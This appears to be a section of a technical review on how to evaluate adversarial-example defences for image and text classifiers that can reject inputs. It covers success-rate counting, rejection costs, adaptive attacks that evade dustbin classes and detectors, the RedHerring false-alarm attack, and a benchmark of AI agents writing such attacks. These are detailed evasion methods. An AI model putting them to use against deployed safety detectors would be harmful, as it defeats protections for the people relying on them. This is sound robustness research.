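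In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and other researchers said that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini and Tramèr later helped build a test of whether AI agents can write them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents each defence's paper and code and asked for adversarial examples that break the defence. One agent succeeded on 75% of 24 simplified defences from a self-study course but on only 13% of defences in real research code. Another agent, using a stronger model, succeeded on 54% and 21% respectively. Putting a published attack on the defence into the agent's context did not help much. These agents used models from early 2025, and AI agents have since become far more capable at programming and research, so the figures don't show what current agents could do.

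### Which defences get re-tested

Re-testers tend to choose defences they suspect, so "13 out of 13" is not a reliable failure rate for published defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, so their 13 cases are not a random sample. They say that they reported every defence they initially selected, which rules out leaving out failed attacks afterwards. Researchers also have little incentive to publish an attack that fails. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, but nobody keeps a similar count of failed attacks.

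The ICLR study is better evidence on this point because it covered every paper at one conference that met its criteria. Seven of nine is therefore a real rate, though for a small group in a single year. Croce and Hein searched more widely but depended on developers to share their models, and several did not reply. *AutoAdvExBench* identified 211 suitable defences with public code, but only 46 papers' code could be made to run. Most of the failures came from outdated software and missing instructions, which are not evidence for or against robustness. For a defence that nobody else has attacked, the developers' own figure remains an upper bound on robustness, and the re-tests offer no reliable way to estimate how far it would fall.

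## Counting success when a classifier can reject an input

Some classifiers can reject an image instead of labeling it. An attack on such a classifier can end in a correct label, a wrong label or a rejection. Researchers count a correct label as a failure for the attacker and a wrong label as a success, but they disagree about how to count a rejection. Their choice can change the attack success rate from 0% to 100% on the same results.

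### Two ways to build rejection

To let a network reject inputs, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added a "NULL" label to the usual classes and trained the network on both clean and attacked images. The more pixels an attack had changed, the higher the NULL probability the network was trained to give. If half of the adversarial examples in a trial attack needed at most a certain number of changed pixels, a training image with that many changed pixels got a NULL probability of 0.5. On MNIST, the correct digit then got 0.45, and the other nine digits shared the remaining 0.05. Hosseini and colleagues avoided training the network to reject every altered image because ordinary test images also differ slightly from the training images, so such a network would do badly on clean data.

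In *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018), Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues trained a similar "dustbin" class without adversarial examples. For MNIST, they filled it with 10,000 pictures of letters and 15,000 images made by averaging two digits from different classes. They expected that a network that learns to reject inputs outside its classes would also reject many adversarial examples.

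The other way is to leave the classes alone and reject an image when its highest score falls below a threshold θ. The score can be the network's highest probability, or a measure of how close the image's internal features are to those of the training images. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, write such a threshold as an extra class whose score is always θ. Suppose a network gives an image of a husky these probabilities: husky 0.55, malamute 0.40 and airplane 0.05. With θ = 0.60, the full list of scores is

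(0.55, 0.40, 0.05, 0.60)

and rejection wins because it has the highest score. If an attacker raises malamute to 0.70 and lowers husky to 0.25, malamute wins and the classifier accepts the wrong label. Both designs therefore follow the same rule, that the highest score wins, and the same ways of counting success apply to both.

A trained rejection output depends on the image, so an attacker can follow its gradient to raise or lower it. A constant rejection score has no gradient, and the attacker can get an image into or out of rejection only by changing the other scores. Hosseini and colleagues argued against thresholds on the network's probability because adversarial examples can make a network highly confident in a wrong label. Experiments are needed to measure how often attacks avoid either kind of rejection.

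### One set of results, three success rates

Suppose someone attacks 1,000 images that a classifier accepts and labels correctly when clean. After the attack, the classifier labels 300 correctly, rejects 550 and mislabels 150.

| How rejection counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| As a successful defence | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |
| As a failure of the classifier | (550 + 150) / 1,000 | 70% |
| Not at all, because only accepted images count | 150 / (300 + 150) | 33% |

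Papers that propose a rejection method often use the count that gives 15%. Hosseini and colleagues treat an attack that ends in NULL as a failed attack, since the attacker wants to avoid detection and a NULL label signals suspicious activity. Abbasi and colleagues define the error on adversarial examples as

error = 1 − (accuracy + rejection)

which here is 1 − (0.30 + 0.55) = 0.15. Crecchi and colleagues count an attacked image as correctly classified if the classifier either rejects it or gives it its true label, so they would report an accuracy of 85%.

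The 70% follows from the ordinary definition of robust accuracy, which counts any output other than the correct label as an error, including a rejection.

The 33% indicates how reliable the labels on accepted inputs are. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, list among their goals high accuracy on inputs where their detector finds no attack. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, also appear to measure errors this way. For one CIFAR-10 classifier under attack, they report an error of 67.7% and a rejection rate of 49.3%. These add up to 117%, so the error can't be the share of all images that the classifier accepted and mislabelled. It is probably the share of accepted images that were mislabelled, which would mean the classifier accepted and mislabelled about 34% of all images.

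A result from Abbasi and colleagues shows how much the counts can differ. They made adversarial examples with BIM on a separate network, so this was not a white-box test, and tried them on their MNIST network with the dustbin class. The network rejected them all, so the error by their formula was 0%. If rejection counts as a failure, the ASR was 100%, worse than the 83.63% for the ordinary network without a dustbin class. The rate over accepted images is undefined because no images were accepted. The dustbin network still labelled 99.48% of clean digits correctly, so it was not rejecting everything.

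Counting only accepted images can also make a classifier look better when it gives fewer correct answers, so accuracy on accepted images should be reported with the rejection rate. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that labelled 84.84% of clean images correctly. Adding a confidence threshold raised its accuracy on accepted images to 90.55%, but the network rejected 13.00% of the images. It labelled 0.87 × 90.55% = 78.8% of all images correctly, about six points fewer than without the threshold.

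One run of an attack usually can't measure all three rates. In the example with 1,000 images, some of the 550 rejected images may have other changes within the budget that lead to an accepted wrong label, and some of the 300 correctly labelled images may have changes that lead to rejection. To measure the 15% properly, the attack has to search for wrong labels that the classifier accepts. To measure the 70%, it should search for a wrong label or a rejection, whichever is easier to reach. An attack with the wrong goal will understate the attack success rate.

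### Why clean rejections must count

If rejection always counted as a successful defence, a classifier that rejected every input would be impossible to beat. It would never give a wrong label, and its error under Abbasi and colleagues' formula would be 0%. Kato and colleagues make the same point about training, where a classifier can reject all the data if rejection carries no penalty.

The usual remedy is to count the rejection of a clean image as an error. Chen and colleagues compare two measures, the second of which they take from a 2022 paper by Tramèr:

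standard robust error = 1 − robust accuracy

robust error with detection = share of images for which f(x) ≠ y, or for which f(x + δ) is a wrong label for some allowed δ

A rejection counts as f(x) ≠ y but not as "a wrong label". A classifier that rejects everything therefore has 100% error on both measures. The two measures are equal for a classifier that never rejects. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus the robust error with detection.

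Suppose the 1,000 images above came from a test set of 1,250, and that the classifier mislabelled 150 of the other 250 clean images and rejected 100. Its robust error with detection is then at least (150 + 100 + 150) / 1,250 = 32%, and its standard robust error is at least (150 + 100 + 700) / 1,250 = 76%.

Some papers count rejections of clean images as errors only when there is no attack, which distorts their accuracy curves. Crecchi and colleagues set their thresholds to reject 10% of clean images. At ε = 0, those rejections lower the accuracy, but at any larger ε a rejection counts as correct. If a classifier labels 88% of clean images correctly, rejects 10% and mislabels 2%, a change too small to affect any of its outputs would raise its reported accuracy from 88% to 98%. Crecchi and colleagues found that the accuracy of all their detectors rose at small budgets. They explain that slightly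 altered images end up far from the training data, where the detectors reject them. That may be part of the reason, but the counting rule would produce a rise on its own, so the rise is not evidence of robustness. Robust error with detection has no such jump, because a rejected clean image remains an error at every budget.

### A classifier that rejects tiny changes

Even when rejected clean images count as errors, a classifier can have zero robust error with detection and still be useless on anything but the exact test images. It would only have to label every clean test image correctly and reject every other image, however small the difference.

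Chen and colleagues found a method that comes close to this. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced in 2020, trains a network to be less confident on attacked images and rejects images on which its confidence is low. On MNIST, the CCAT network rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. Its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50% at ε = 0.4, a larger budget than the 0.3 used to train most of the networks in the comparison. Adversarially trained networks with an ordinary confidence threshold scored 0% at that budget, so CCAT looked far more robust.

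However, changes of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the budget or about five steps on the 0 to 255 scale, were enough to make the CCAT network reject 99.30% of the test digits. An attacker could therefore stop the network from reading almost any digit without visibly altering it. The rejection rate on clean images does not measure this weakness because it covers only unaltered images. Chen and colleagues searched for these changes deliberately, so the result does not show that random noise of the same size would usually cause a rejection.

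### Rejection costs and the rejection curve

Chen and colleagues propose making the penalty for rejecting an image depend on how much the image was changed. A classifier ought to be able to label an image that has barely changed, so the penalty for rejecting it should be high. A large change can make an image hard to classify, and rejecting it may then be the best option.

Write c(r) for the cost of rejecting an image after a change of size r. This cost lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as r grows. A correct label costs 0 and a wrong label costs 1. Then

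total robust loss = average over images of the highest cost that any allowed change can cause

They use two forms of c(r). The step cost is 1 for changes up to a chosen fraction of the budget and 0 for larger ones. The ramp cost is

c(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

where a larger t makes the cost fall faster. If the change uses half the budget, rejection costs 0.5 with t = 1, 0.25 with t = 2 and about 0.06 with t = 4.

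The right cost depends on the application, and the people who test a classifier may not know what it will be. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a whole curve. For each α between 0 and 1, define

R(α) = share of images that some change of size up to αε gets rejected, or that some change of size up to ε gets mislabelled

The budget ε stays fixed along the curve, and only the treatment of rejection changes. At α = 0, only rejections of clean images count as errors, so R(0) is the robust error with detection. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget counts as an error, so R(1) is the standard robust error. The curve can't fall as α increases, and it is flat for a classifier that never rejects.

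In an example based on one by Chen and colleagues, a classifier has two classes and rejects every image within 0.25ε of the boundary between them. A clean image lies on the correct side, 0.75ε from the boundary.

1. A change smaller than 0.5ε leaves the image more than 0.25ε from the boundary, so the classifier still labels it correctly.
2. A change of 0.5ε or more can bring the image into the rejection zone.
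3. A change of the full ε can take the image at most 0.25ε past the boundary. The rejection zone covers both sides, so the classifier still rejects the image and never mislabels it.

This image counts as an error only when α is at least 0.5. Without the rejection zone, an attacker could get it mislabelled, and it would count as an error at every α. But the zone can also add errors. An image 1.1ε from the boundary would be safe from the attacker if there were no zone, but the zone means that a change of 0.85ε gets it rejected, so it counts as an error when α is 0.85 or more. Rejection therefore tends to lower the curve at small α and can raise it at large α.

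The curve also gives the total robust loss for any cost that falls from 1 to 0 across the budget. For a step cost that ends at α, the loss is R(α). For the ramp cost with t = 1, it is the area under the curve. In the example, the image 0.75ε from the boundary contributes 0 to the curve up to α = 0.5 and 1 after that, so its area is 0.5. Calculating the loss directly gives the same value, because the smallest change that gets the image rejected is 0.5ε, and the rejection cost at that size is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

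For the CCAT network on MNIST at ε = 0.4, the curve starts at 24.5% and rises only to 25.2% at α = 0.01, a change of about one step on the 0 to 255 scale, but it reaches 99.4% at α = 0.05. A paper that reported only the start of the curve would miss most of this weakness.

The cost of rejection can also change which defence looks best. The next table compares four of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Their own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), implements the rejection zone by running a short PGD attack on every incoming image and rejecting the image if its label changes. The first column of results gives the robust error with detection, and the others give total robust losses with ramp costs.

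| Method | Rejecting changed images is free | Ramp, t = 4 | Ramp, t = 2 | Ramp, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with CPR | 3.9% | 5.9% | 13.3% | 29.5% |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 6.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Network with an extra rejection class | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| CCAT | 16.8% | 89.4% | 94.5% | 97.2% |

CPR has the lowest error when there is no penalty for rejecting changed images, but it ranks third of the four when the penalty falls linearly. Chen and colleagues explain that small changes to MNIST digits are easy to classify and that CPR tends to reject large ones, which the linear ramp penalises more heavily. The network with an extra rejection class has the same loss in every column, so forced rejections did not measurably increase its error. It also rejected no clean digits, which suggests that it hardly used the extra class. These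 figures come from 1,000 test images, so the difference between 13.3% and 13.5% is too small to be meaningful.

To measure each point on the curve, Chen and colleagues attacked every image, searching for a perturbation within αε that the classifier rejects and for one within ε that it accepts and mislabels. They counted an image as an error if any attack succeeded. Attacks can miss errors that exist, so the measured curve is a lower bound on the true one.

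### When rejection is a safe answer

The right count depends on what happens after a rejection. Kato and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to a wrong label and a fixed loss c, between 0 and 0.5, to every rejection. They set the upper limit at 0.5 because a classifier with two classes could do at least as well by guessing if c were that high. The average loss on the 1,000 images is 0.15 + 0.55c. If the same classifier without rejection would have labelled 600 of them correctly and 400 wrongly, its average loss would have been 0.40, so rejection reduces the loss only if c is below about 0.45.

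Rejecting an input does little harm when a person or a new measurement can take over. In medical diagnosis, Hosseini and colleagues note, a rejected sample may lead to more tests, which is far better than a decision based on a manipulated sample. Miller and colleagues suggest taking a new scan if the system detects an attack on an X-ray or MRI image. They also point to authentication, where a system can deny access when its decision is uncertain. In these cases, it makes sense to count rejection as a successful defence and report the 15%.

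Miller and colleagues add that sometimes only the attacker has any use for the correct label. If attackers alter an image from their own collection and submit it, nobody else needs to know what it shows. The same applies if only the attacker will see the classifier's answer. But if an honest user sends an image and someone alters it on the way, the user still needs an answer and won't get one if the classifier rejects the image.

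Self-driving cars show why the fallback after a rejection matters. Miller and colleagues propose that a car that detects an attack should slow down, pull over and wait for instructions, and Hosseini and colleagues would have it alert the driver to take over. Chen and colleagues argue that rejection has drawbacks, since a car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign may be unable to determine how to react and may need a human to step in. Stopping is probably safer than misreading the sign, but an attacker who wants to block a road would only need a sticker that makes cars reject the sign. Against this attacker, every forced rejection counts as a successful attack, so the 70% is the relevant figure.

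An attacker can also target the human fallback. Suppose a service handles 100,000 images a day and its classifier rejects 2% of them, leaving 2,000 for staff to check. An attacker who submits another 10,000 images that are all rejected raises the staff's workload to 12,000 without causing any wrong labels.

Recent work has built attacks for this purpose. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, considers websites that use one model to classify posts and a separate detector to flag posts that someone may have manipulated. A human moderator checks the flagged posts. The attack tries to make the detector raise an alarm while the classifier continues to give the correct label, so that moderators waste time and lose trust in the detector. It works as follows:

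1. Remove each word in turn to see how much the classifier's probability changes, and choose the word that matters most.
2. Ask a language model for words that would fit next to the chosen word.
3. Add the first suggestion that sets off the detector without changing the classifier's label.
4. If none does, add the suggestion that brings the detector closest to an alarm, and move on to the next word.

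Rusert tested the attack on four text datasets and three detectors. The detectors' average accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and the dataset, while the classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or improved. In one test on film reviews, a detector wrongly flagged about 14% of the original texts. After the attack, it flagged about 91%, and the classifier labelled 98.9% of the reviews correctly.

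These alarms make moderators check thousands of posts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. If a detector is only meant to spot tampering, it is fair to say the alarms aren't false, since someone did alter the texts. Rusert also tried a simple defence based on the classifier's confidence, which restored much of the detectors' accuracy but not all of it.

The attack needs confidence scores from both models, and the experiments cover only text, so the figures do not carry over to image classifiers. The CCAT result is more direct evidence that forced rejection can work on images. In both cases, an ASR that counts rejection as a successful defence would count the attack as a failure whenever it caused the rejection the attacker wanted.

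## Attack experiments on classifiers with a rejection class

Researchers designed FGSM, BIM, PGD and ILLC for classifiers that label every input. Against a classifier that can reject inputs, these attacks often produce inputs that it rejects and miss others that it would have accepted and mislabeled.

### Why standard attacks end in rejection

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label. It can do this by moving probability to any other output, including rejection. Suppose a network has a trained rejection output, and two altered versions of a husky photograph lie within the budget:

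| | Husky | Malamute | Rejection | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3.00 | Rejected |
| Image B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.20 | Accepted as a malamute |

PGD selects image A over image B because image A has the higher loss. If the evaluator keeps only the image with the highest loss and counts rejection as a successful defence, the attack fails on this photograph, although the classifier would have assigned image B to a wrong class.

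The gradient has the same bias, because it pushes the image toward rejection just as it does toward any other wrong output. If the network has learned to reject altered images, this push may grow stronger as the attack proceeds.

Confidence thresholds cause a similar problem, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label will often stop where the network is unsure, and the threshold will reject the image. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) add in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* that an attack unaware of the defence may move images into regions that the classifier rejects, so it may rarely succeed.

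ILLC can end up targeting the rejection class. Suppose a network gives a clean image probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03 for three real classes and 0.01 for rejection. Rejection is the least likely output, so every ILLC step pushes the image towards rejection. If the attack reaches this target on every image, its target rate is 100%, but its success rate is 0% when rejection counts as a successful defence. Rejection could easily be the target in practice, because a good classifier gives it a low probability on clean images.

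The simple correction is to target the least likely real class, which here is the third. If the classifier has a trained rejection output, lowering the loss for that class also reduces the probability of rejection. The correction doesn't help against a separate detector, because ILLC's loss doesn't include the detector's score.

### Objectives that require acceptance

The attack needs an objective that rewards a wrong real label and acceptance together. For a classifier whose highest score wins, one such objective is

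J(x′) = highest score of any wrong real class − the larger of the correct class's score and the rejection score

J is positive exactly when the classifier accepts a wrong label. If the scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, J is ln(0.15/0.80) ≈ −1.67 for image A and ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.69 for image B, so an attack that maximises J selects image B. The same formula applies to rejection by a threshold if the rejection score is a constant θ.

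When a separate detector gives each input a suspicion score D and rejects it if D exceeds a threshold, the attack can minimise

−L(θ, x′, y) + λ × D(x′)

where θ again stands for the classifier's weights and λ sets how much the detector matters. If λ is too small, the attack may find wrong labels that the detector flags. If λ is too large, it may find images that pass the detector but keep their correct labels. The best λ can differ between images, so an evaluator should try several and combine the results image by image.

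Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Sotgiu and colleagues cite this paper as part of the evidence that simple changes to an attack can be enough to evade detection.

### Dustbin classes and transferred attacks

In 2018, Abbasi and colleagues tested their dustbin networks with attacks generated on other networks. Their threat model assumes an attacker who does not know about the defence and trains a separate network on ordinary images. That network has no dustbin output, so the attacker cannot design the attacks to trigger or avoid rejection.

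The experiments used five methods to attack images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. FGSM and its targeted version used ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and BIM used budgets of 0.2 and 0.05. The others were DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that raises a wrong class's score above the correct class's score by a chosen margin. The table gives the share of attacked images that each network accepted and mislabelled.

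| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, dustbin | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, dustbin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.9% | 0.1% | 63.8% | 26.8% |
| Targeted FGSM | 80.0% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| BIM | 83.6% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 32.2% |
| DeepFool | 98.1% | 4.8% | 43.2% | 18.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 77.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 21.5% |

The MNIST results depended heavily on the training images for the dustbin class. When these were only pictures of letters, the network still accepted and mislabelled 83.8% of the DeepFool images. Adding blends of two digits cut this to 4.8%. Abbasi and colleagues had added the blends to help with attacks that make very small changes, which leave an image looking much more like a digit than a letter.

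Under all five attacks on CIFAR-10, the dustbin network mislabelled fewer images than the ordinary network but also labelled fewer correctly. Under BIM, for example, it labelled 41.9% correctly, compared with 50.3% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean images was also about four points lower, at 86.65%.

These results come from transferred attacks, whose strength depends on the attack settings. When Abbasi and colleagues set the Carlini and Wagner margin to 0, the ordinary MNIST network classified 97% of the attacked images correctly. With the margin of 20 used for the table, it classified only 22.5% correctly. The results do not cover attackers who can use the gradient of the dustbin output, and Abbasi and colleagues left white-box tests to later work.

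### Deep Neural Rejection under an aware attack

Sotgiu and colleagues propose Deep Neural Rejection, a defence that looks for unusual features at three layers of a network. It trains a separate classifier on each layer's features and uses a fourth to combine their scores. The scores fall as an image moves away from the training data, and the defence rejects the image if no class scores above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images.

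They tested the defence only with an attack that knows about it, and gave no measured results for an unaware attack. Their white-box attack is a form of PGD with an ℓ2 budget, and it minimises

correct class's score − highest score of any wrong real class

The results are averages over five runs, each with 1,000 test images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. At small budgets, the rejection rate rose as ε increased. At larger budgets it fell, because the attacked images became indistinguishable from training images in the features the defence uses. A test confined to small budgets would therefore have missed the point at which the defence fails. Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than an earlier version that uses only the last layer, and both did better than a network without rejection.

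The attack's objective excludes rejection as a target but does not require the classifier to accept the image. Suppose the threshold is 0.60. An image that scores 0.10 for husky and 0.55 for malamute has an objective of −0.45, and the classifier rejects it. Another image scores 0.50 for husky and 0.65 for malamute, so its objective is −0.15, and the classifier accepts it as a malamute. Because the attack minimizes the objective, it selects the rejected image. Sotgiu and colleagues show their attack avoiding the rejection region in a two-dimensional example, but it could still end in that region on real images, and the measured accuracy could then be too high.

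### Rectified confidence

A confidence threshold gives an ordinary network almost no protection, as Hosseini and colleagues had warned. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD. Its accuracy was 0.22% before rejection and 0.18% on accepted images, with the threshold set to keep 95% of correct answers. For an adversarially trained network, the same kind of threshold raised accuracy from 53.58% to 57.23%.

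Pang and colleagues also tried an ideal score, the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Rejecting images with a low score raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 88.75%. A deployed system can't compute this score because it has no access to the true label, so they trained an extra part of the network to estimate it. They multiplied the network's confidence by a learned correction and called the product rectified confidence.

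Under PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts at ε = 8/255, accuracy on accepted images was 58.21% with rectified confidence and 57.30% with ordinary confidence. This attack was designed only to fool the classifier. Attacks designed to evade rejection as well used five different objectives that combined misclassification with high rectified confidence, each run for 500 steps with ten restarts. The paper reports that its method still did better than the alternatives.

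Their results for ordinary confidence thresholds show how the choice of objective can change a comparison:

| What the attack optimises | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 56.73% | 57.88% |
| Confidence, directly | 54.91% | 53.66% |
| Confidence, trying several target classes | 52.19% | 52.04% |

The figures are accuracies on accepted images. TRADES leads by about a point in the first row but not in the other rows, where the attack accounts for the rejection rule.

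Another test searched for the smallest change that fools both the classifier and the rejector. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier alone took an average ℓ∞ change of 15.0 on the 0 to 255 scale, while fooling both took 38.6. An attacked image counted as fooling the rejector only if its score was above the median for the training images, which is much stricter than passing a threshold that rejects 5% of correct answers. The result therefore overstates how hard it is to get past the defence at that threshold.

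Chen and colleagues later tested the rectified-confidence method with their own detection-aware attacks. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its robust error with detection was 51.2%, against 50.0% for adversarial training with an ordinary confidence threshold. These figures come from 1,000 images, so the two methods are effectively tied, with no measurable gain from rectifying the confidence.

### Consistency checks and trained rejection classes

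Attacking CPR, Chen and colleagues' own defence, requires a more complicated objective, because CPR runs its own PGD attack on each incoming image to see whether the label changes. If T(x′) is the image after this internal attack, a successful adversarial example needs the same wrong label on both x′ and T(x′). For each wrong class j, Chen and colleagues therefore maximise

ln pⱼ(x′) + ln pⱼ(T(x′))

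where pⱼ is the probability of class j. They use BPDA because T has no usable gradient. They compared this attack with AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives robust accuracy with detection at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and base network | AutoAttack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 97.6% | 96.1% |
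| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 64.2% | 56.7% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.2% |

AutoAttack overstated robustness in all six cases, by up to 8.2 points. On MNIST, it missed more than a third of the errors that the aware attack found, although the differences in points were small.

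Attacks that force rejections need different objectives, and the best one depends on the network. One of Chen and colleagues' attacks looks for an image whose label changes during CPR's internal check. Against a network trained on MNIST with TRADES, it left 0.4% of images safe from both rejection and mislabelling. Against one trained with ordinary adversarial training, it left 65.8% safe, while another attack, which lowers the network's confidence before and after the check, left 12.3%. Testing with only the first attack would have made the second network look far more robust than the first.

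They also tested a network with a trained rejection class. On CIFAR-10, its robust error with detection was 53.3%, slightly worse than the 50.0% for a simple confidence threshold. CPR, with the same kind of adversarial training as the threshold method, had 43.3%. On MNIST, the error of the network with the rejection class was 100% when they raised the attack budget from the 0.3 used in training to 0.4. This network was a variant, because they had replaced part of the original training method, which aims at provable robustness, with PGD.

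CPR's gain is larger than those of the other methods, but its developers also designed the attacks on it. They designed attacks on the competing defences too, and CCAT performed worse under theirs than under the attack its own developers had used. Outside researchers might similarly find a stronger attack on CPR.

### Using AutoAttack with a detector

AutoAttack can produce misleading rejection rates even when it works as intended. Pang and colleagues note that it returns an adversarial example when it succeeds and the original image when it fails. A detector run on this output is therefore tested on a mixture of attacked and clean images.

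If an attack returns images unchanged when it fails, the rejection rate on its output combines the detector's rates on adversarial and clean images, so it changes with the attack's success rate. Suppose AutoAttack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images and returns the other 600 unchanged. A detector that flags 60% of the successful adversarial examples and 5% of the clean images would flag 240 + 30 = 270 images, or 27%. If the attack had succeeded on only 200 images, the same detector would have flagged 120 + 40 = 160, or 16%.

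This mixture probably explains why, in Pang and colleagues' paper, AutoAttack found more misclassifications than ten-step PGD but seems to have left fewer wrong labels accepted after rejection. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of their adversarially trained network with rectified confidence rose from 48.62% before rejection to 84.32% after it. Under PGD, it rose only from 54.40% to 58.39%. If the threshold rejected exactly 5% of correct answers, the network accepted wrong labels on about 9% of all images under AutoAttack and 37% under PGD.

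The correctly labelled images in AutoAttack's output are unaltered originals, which are usually easy to tell from adversarial examples. PGD also alters the images that the network still labels correctly, and the network may be unsure about them. The AutoAttack figure therefore partly measures how well the rejector separates clean images from attacked ones, which is easier than separating correct answers from wrong ones when every image is attacked.

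AutoAttack also stops attacking an image once it finds a wrong label, even if the detector would flag the result. With a trained rejection output, it would treat the rejection itself as a wrong label and stop. Some of the 240 flagged images in the example may therefore have other changes within the budget that lead to an accepted wrong label. The classifier mislabels 160 images that the detector accepts, so 16% is a lower bound on the share of images that an attacker can get mislabelled and accepted.

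An evaluator can report rejection rates separately for clean images and successful adversarial examples to avoid mixing the two. The evaluator can then continue the attack from AutoAttack's images, using an objective that includes the detector.

### Two recent detectors

Recent papers do attack their detectors directly. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) propose a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct earlier layers' features from the last layer's features. Attacked images tend to cause unusually large reconstruction errors at a few layers. A second test alters the input slightly and measures how much the output changes relative to the internal features.

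The detector looked almost perfect against attacks that were not designed to evade it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 99.85% for FGSM and 99.99% for AutoAttack.

For aware attacks, Yun and colleagues report joint success, which requires the classifier to mislabel an image and the detector to miss it. They measure it only on images that the classifier labels correctly when clean. They used Orthogonal-PGD, which adjusts its steps so that progress on one goal does not undo the other, and PGD on a weighted sum of both goals, with λ set to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table gives joint success on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

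| Classifier and attack | 5% of clean images rejected | 50% of clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Orthogonal-PGD | 66.3% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary, PGD on both goals | 76.6% to 79.3% | 25.2% to 31.5% |
| Adversarially trained, PGD on both goals | 6.4% to 6.7% | 2.7% to 3.7% |

With an ordinary classifier, the detector that had seemed almost perfect missed most of the attacks once the attacker took it into account. Fooling the classifier does conflict to some extent with lowering the reconstruction score. On 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, the gradients for the two goals pointed partly against each other. The attack still achieved both goals on more than three quarters of images at the 5% setting.

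In *Learning to Verify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns the classifier's label too low a probability. The verifier trains on attacked images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. To make these training attacks more convincing, the method uses "activation signatures", recorded patterns of internal activity that distinguish real members of a class from attacked images.

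Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector using that detector's own score. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with about 5.5% of clean images rejected, the verifier missed 57.2% of PGD's successful adversarial examples. Four simpler detectors, based on confidence or internal features, missed 98% to 100%. Most of the verifier's advantage comes from training on attacks aimed at it. In one comparison, it missed 53.8% with this training and 99.8% without it. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but slightly weakened detection, as removing them lowered the miss rate from 57.2% to 51.1%.

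The 57.2% is a share of successful attacks, so it is not directly comparable with Yun and colleagues' joint success rate. But the attacks reached their target label at least 96.4% of the time, so the joint success rate would be about 55% to 57%. Each attack had one preselected target class, and an attacker free to try all nine wrong classes would probably do better.

APGD gave almost the same result on CIFAR-10, as did an attack that started from AutoAttack's images and ran 80 steps of PGD against both networks. This agreement is only modest evidence that the attacks found most of the successes, because all three follow gradients of the same verifier's score. The verifier had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0, six times RobustBench's limit, got past it 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN.

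### Interpreting a low joint success rate

A low joint success rate shows that a particular attack, at a particular rejection threshold, rarely produced an image that the classifier both accepted and mislabeled. The threshold matters because rejecting more images can lower the rate. Under PGD with λ = 1, joint success against Yun and colleagues' detector falls from 79.3% to 31.5% when the share of clean images rejected rises from 5% to 50%.

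The rejection rate should be measured on clean images that were not used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues aimed for a rate of 5% and measured 5.58% on separate images. They also found that the detector could flag too many clean images when the data changed, so they recommend setting the threshold again on images from the new source.

Evaluators also need to report the attack's objective and how widely they searched. In Yun and colleagues' tests, the largest of the three λ values, 1, was the most successful, so a higher value might work better. They name restarts and stronger aware attacks as further work. They also ran a gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries per image, and the system withstood it on 97.6% of images. That attack used only the classifier's output, so it didn't test whether a gradient-free search aimed at the detector would succeed.

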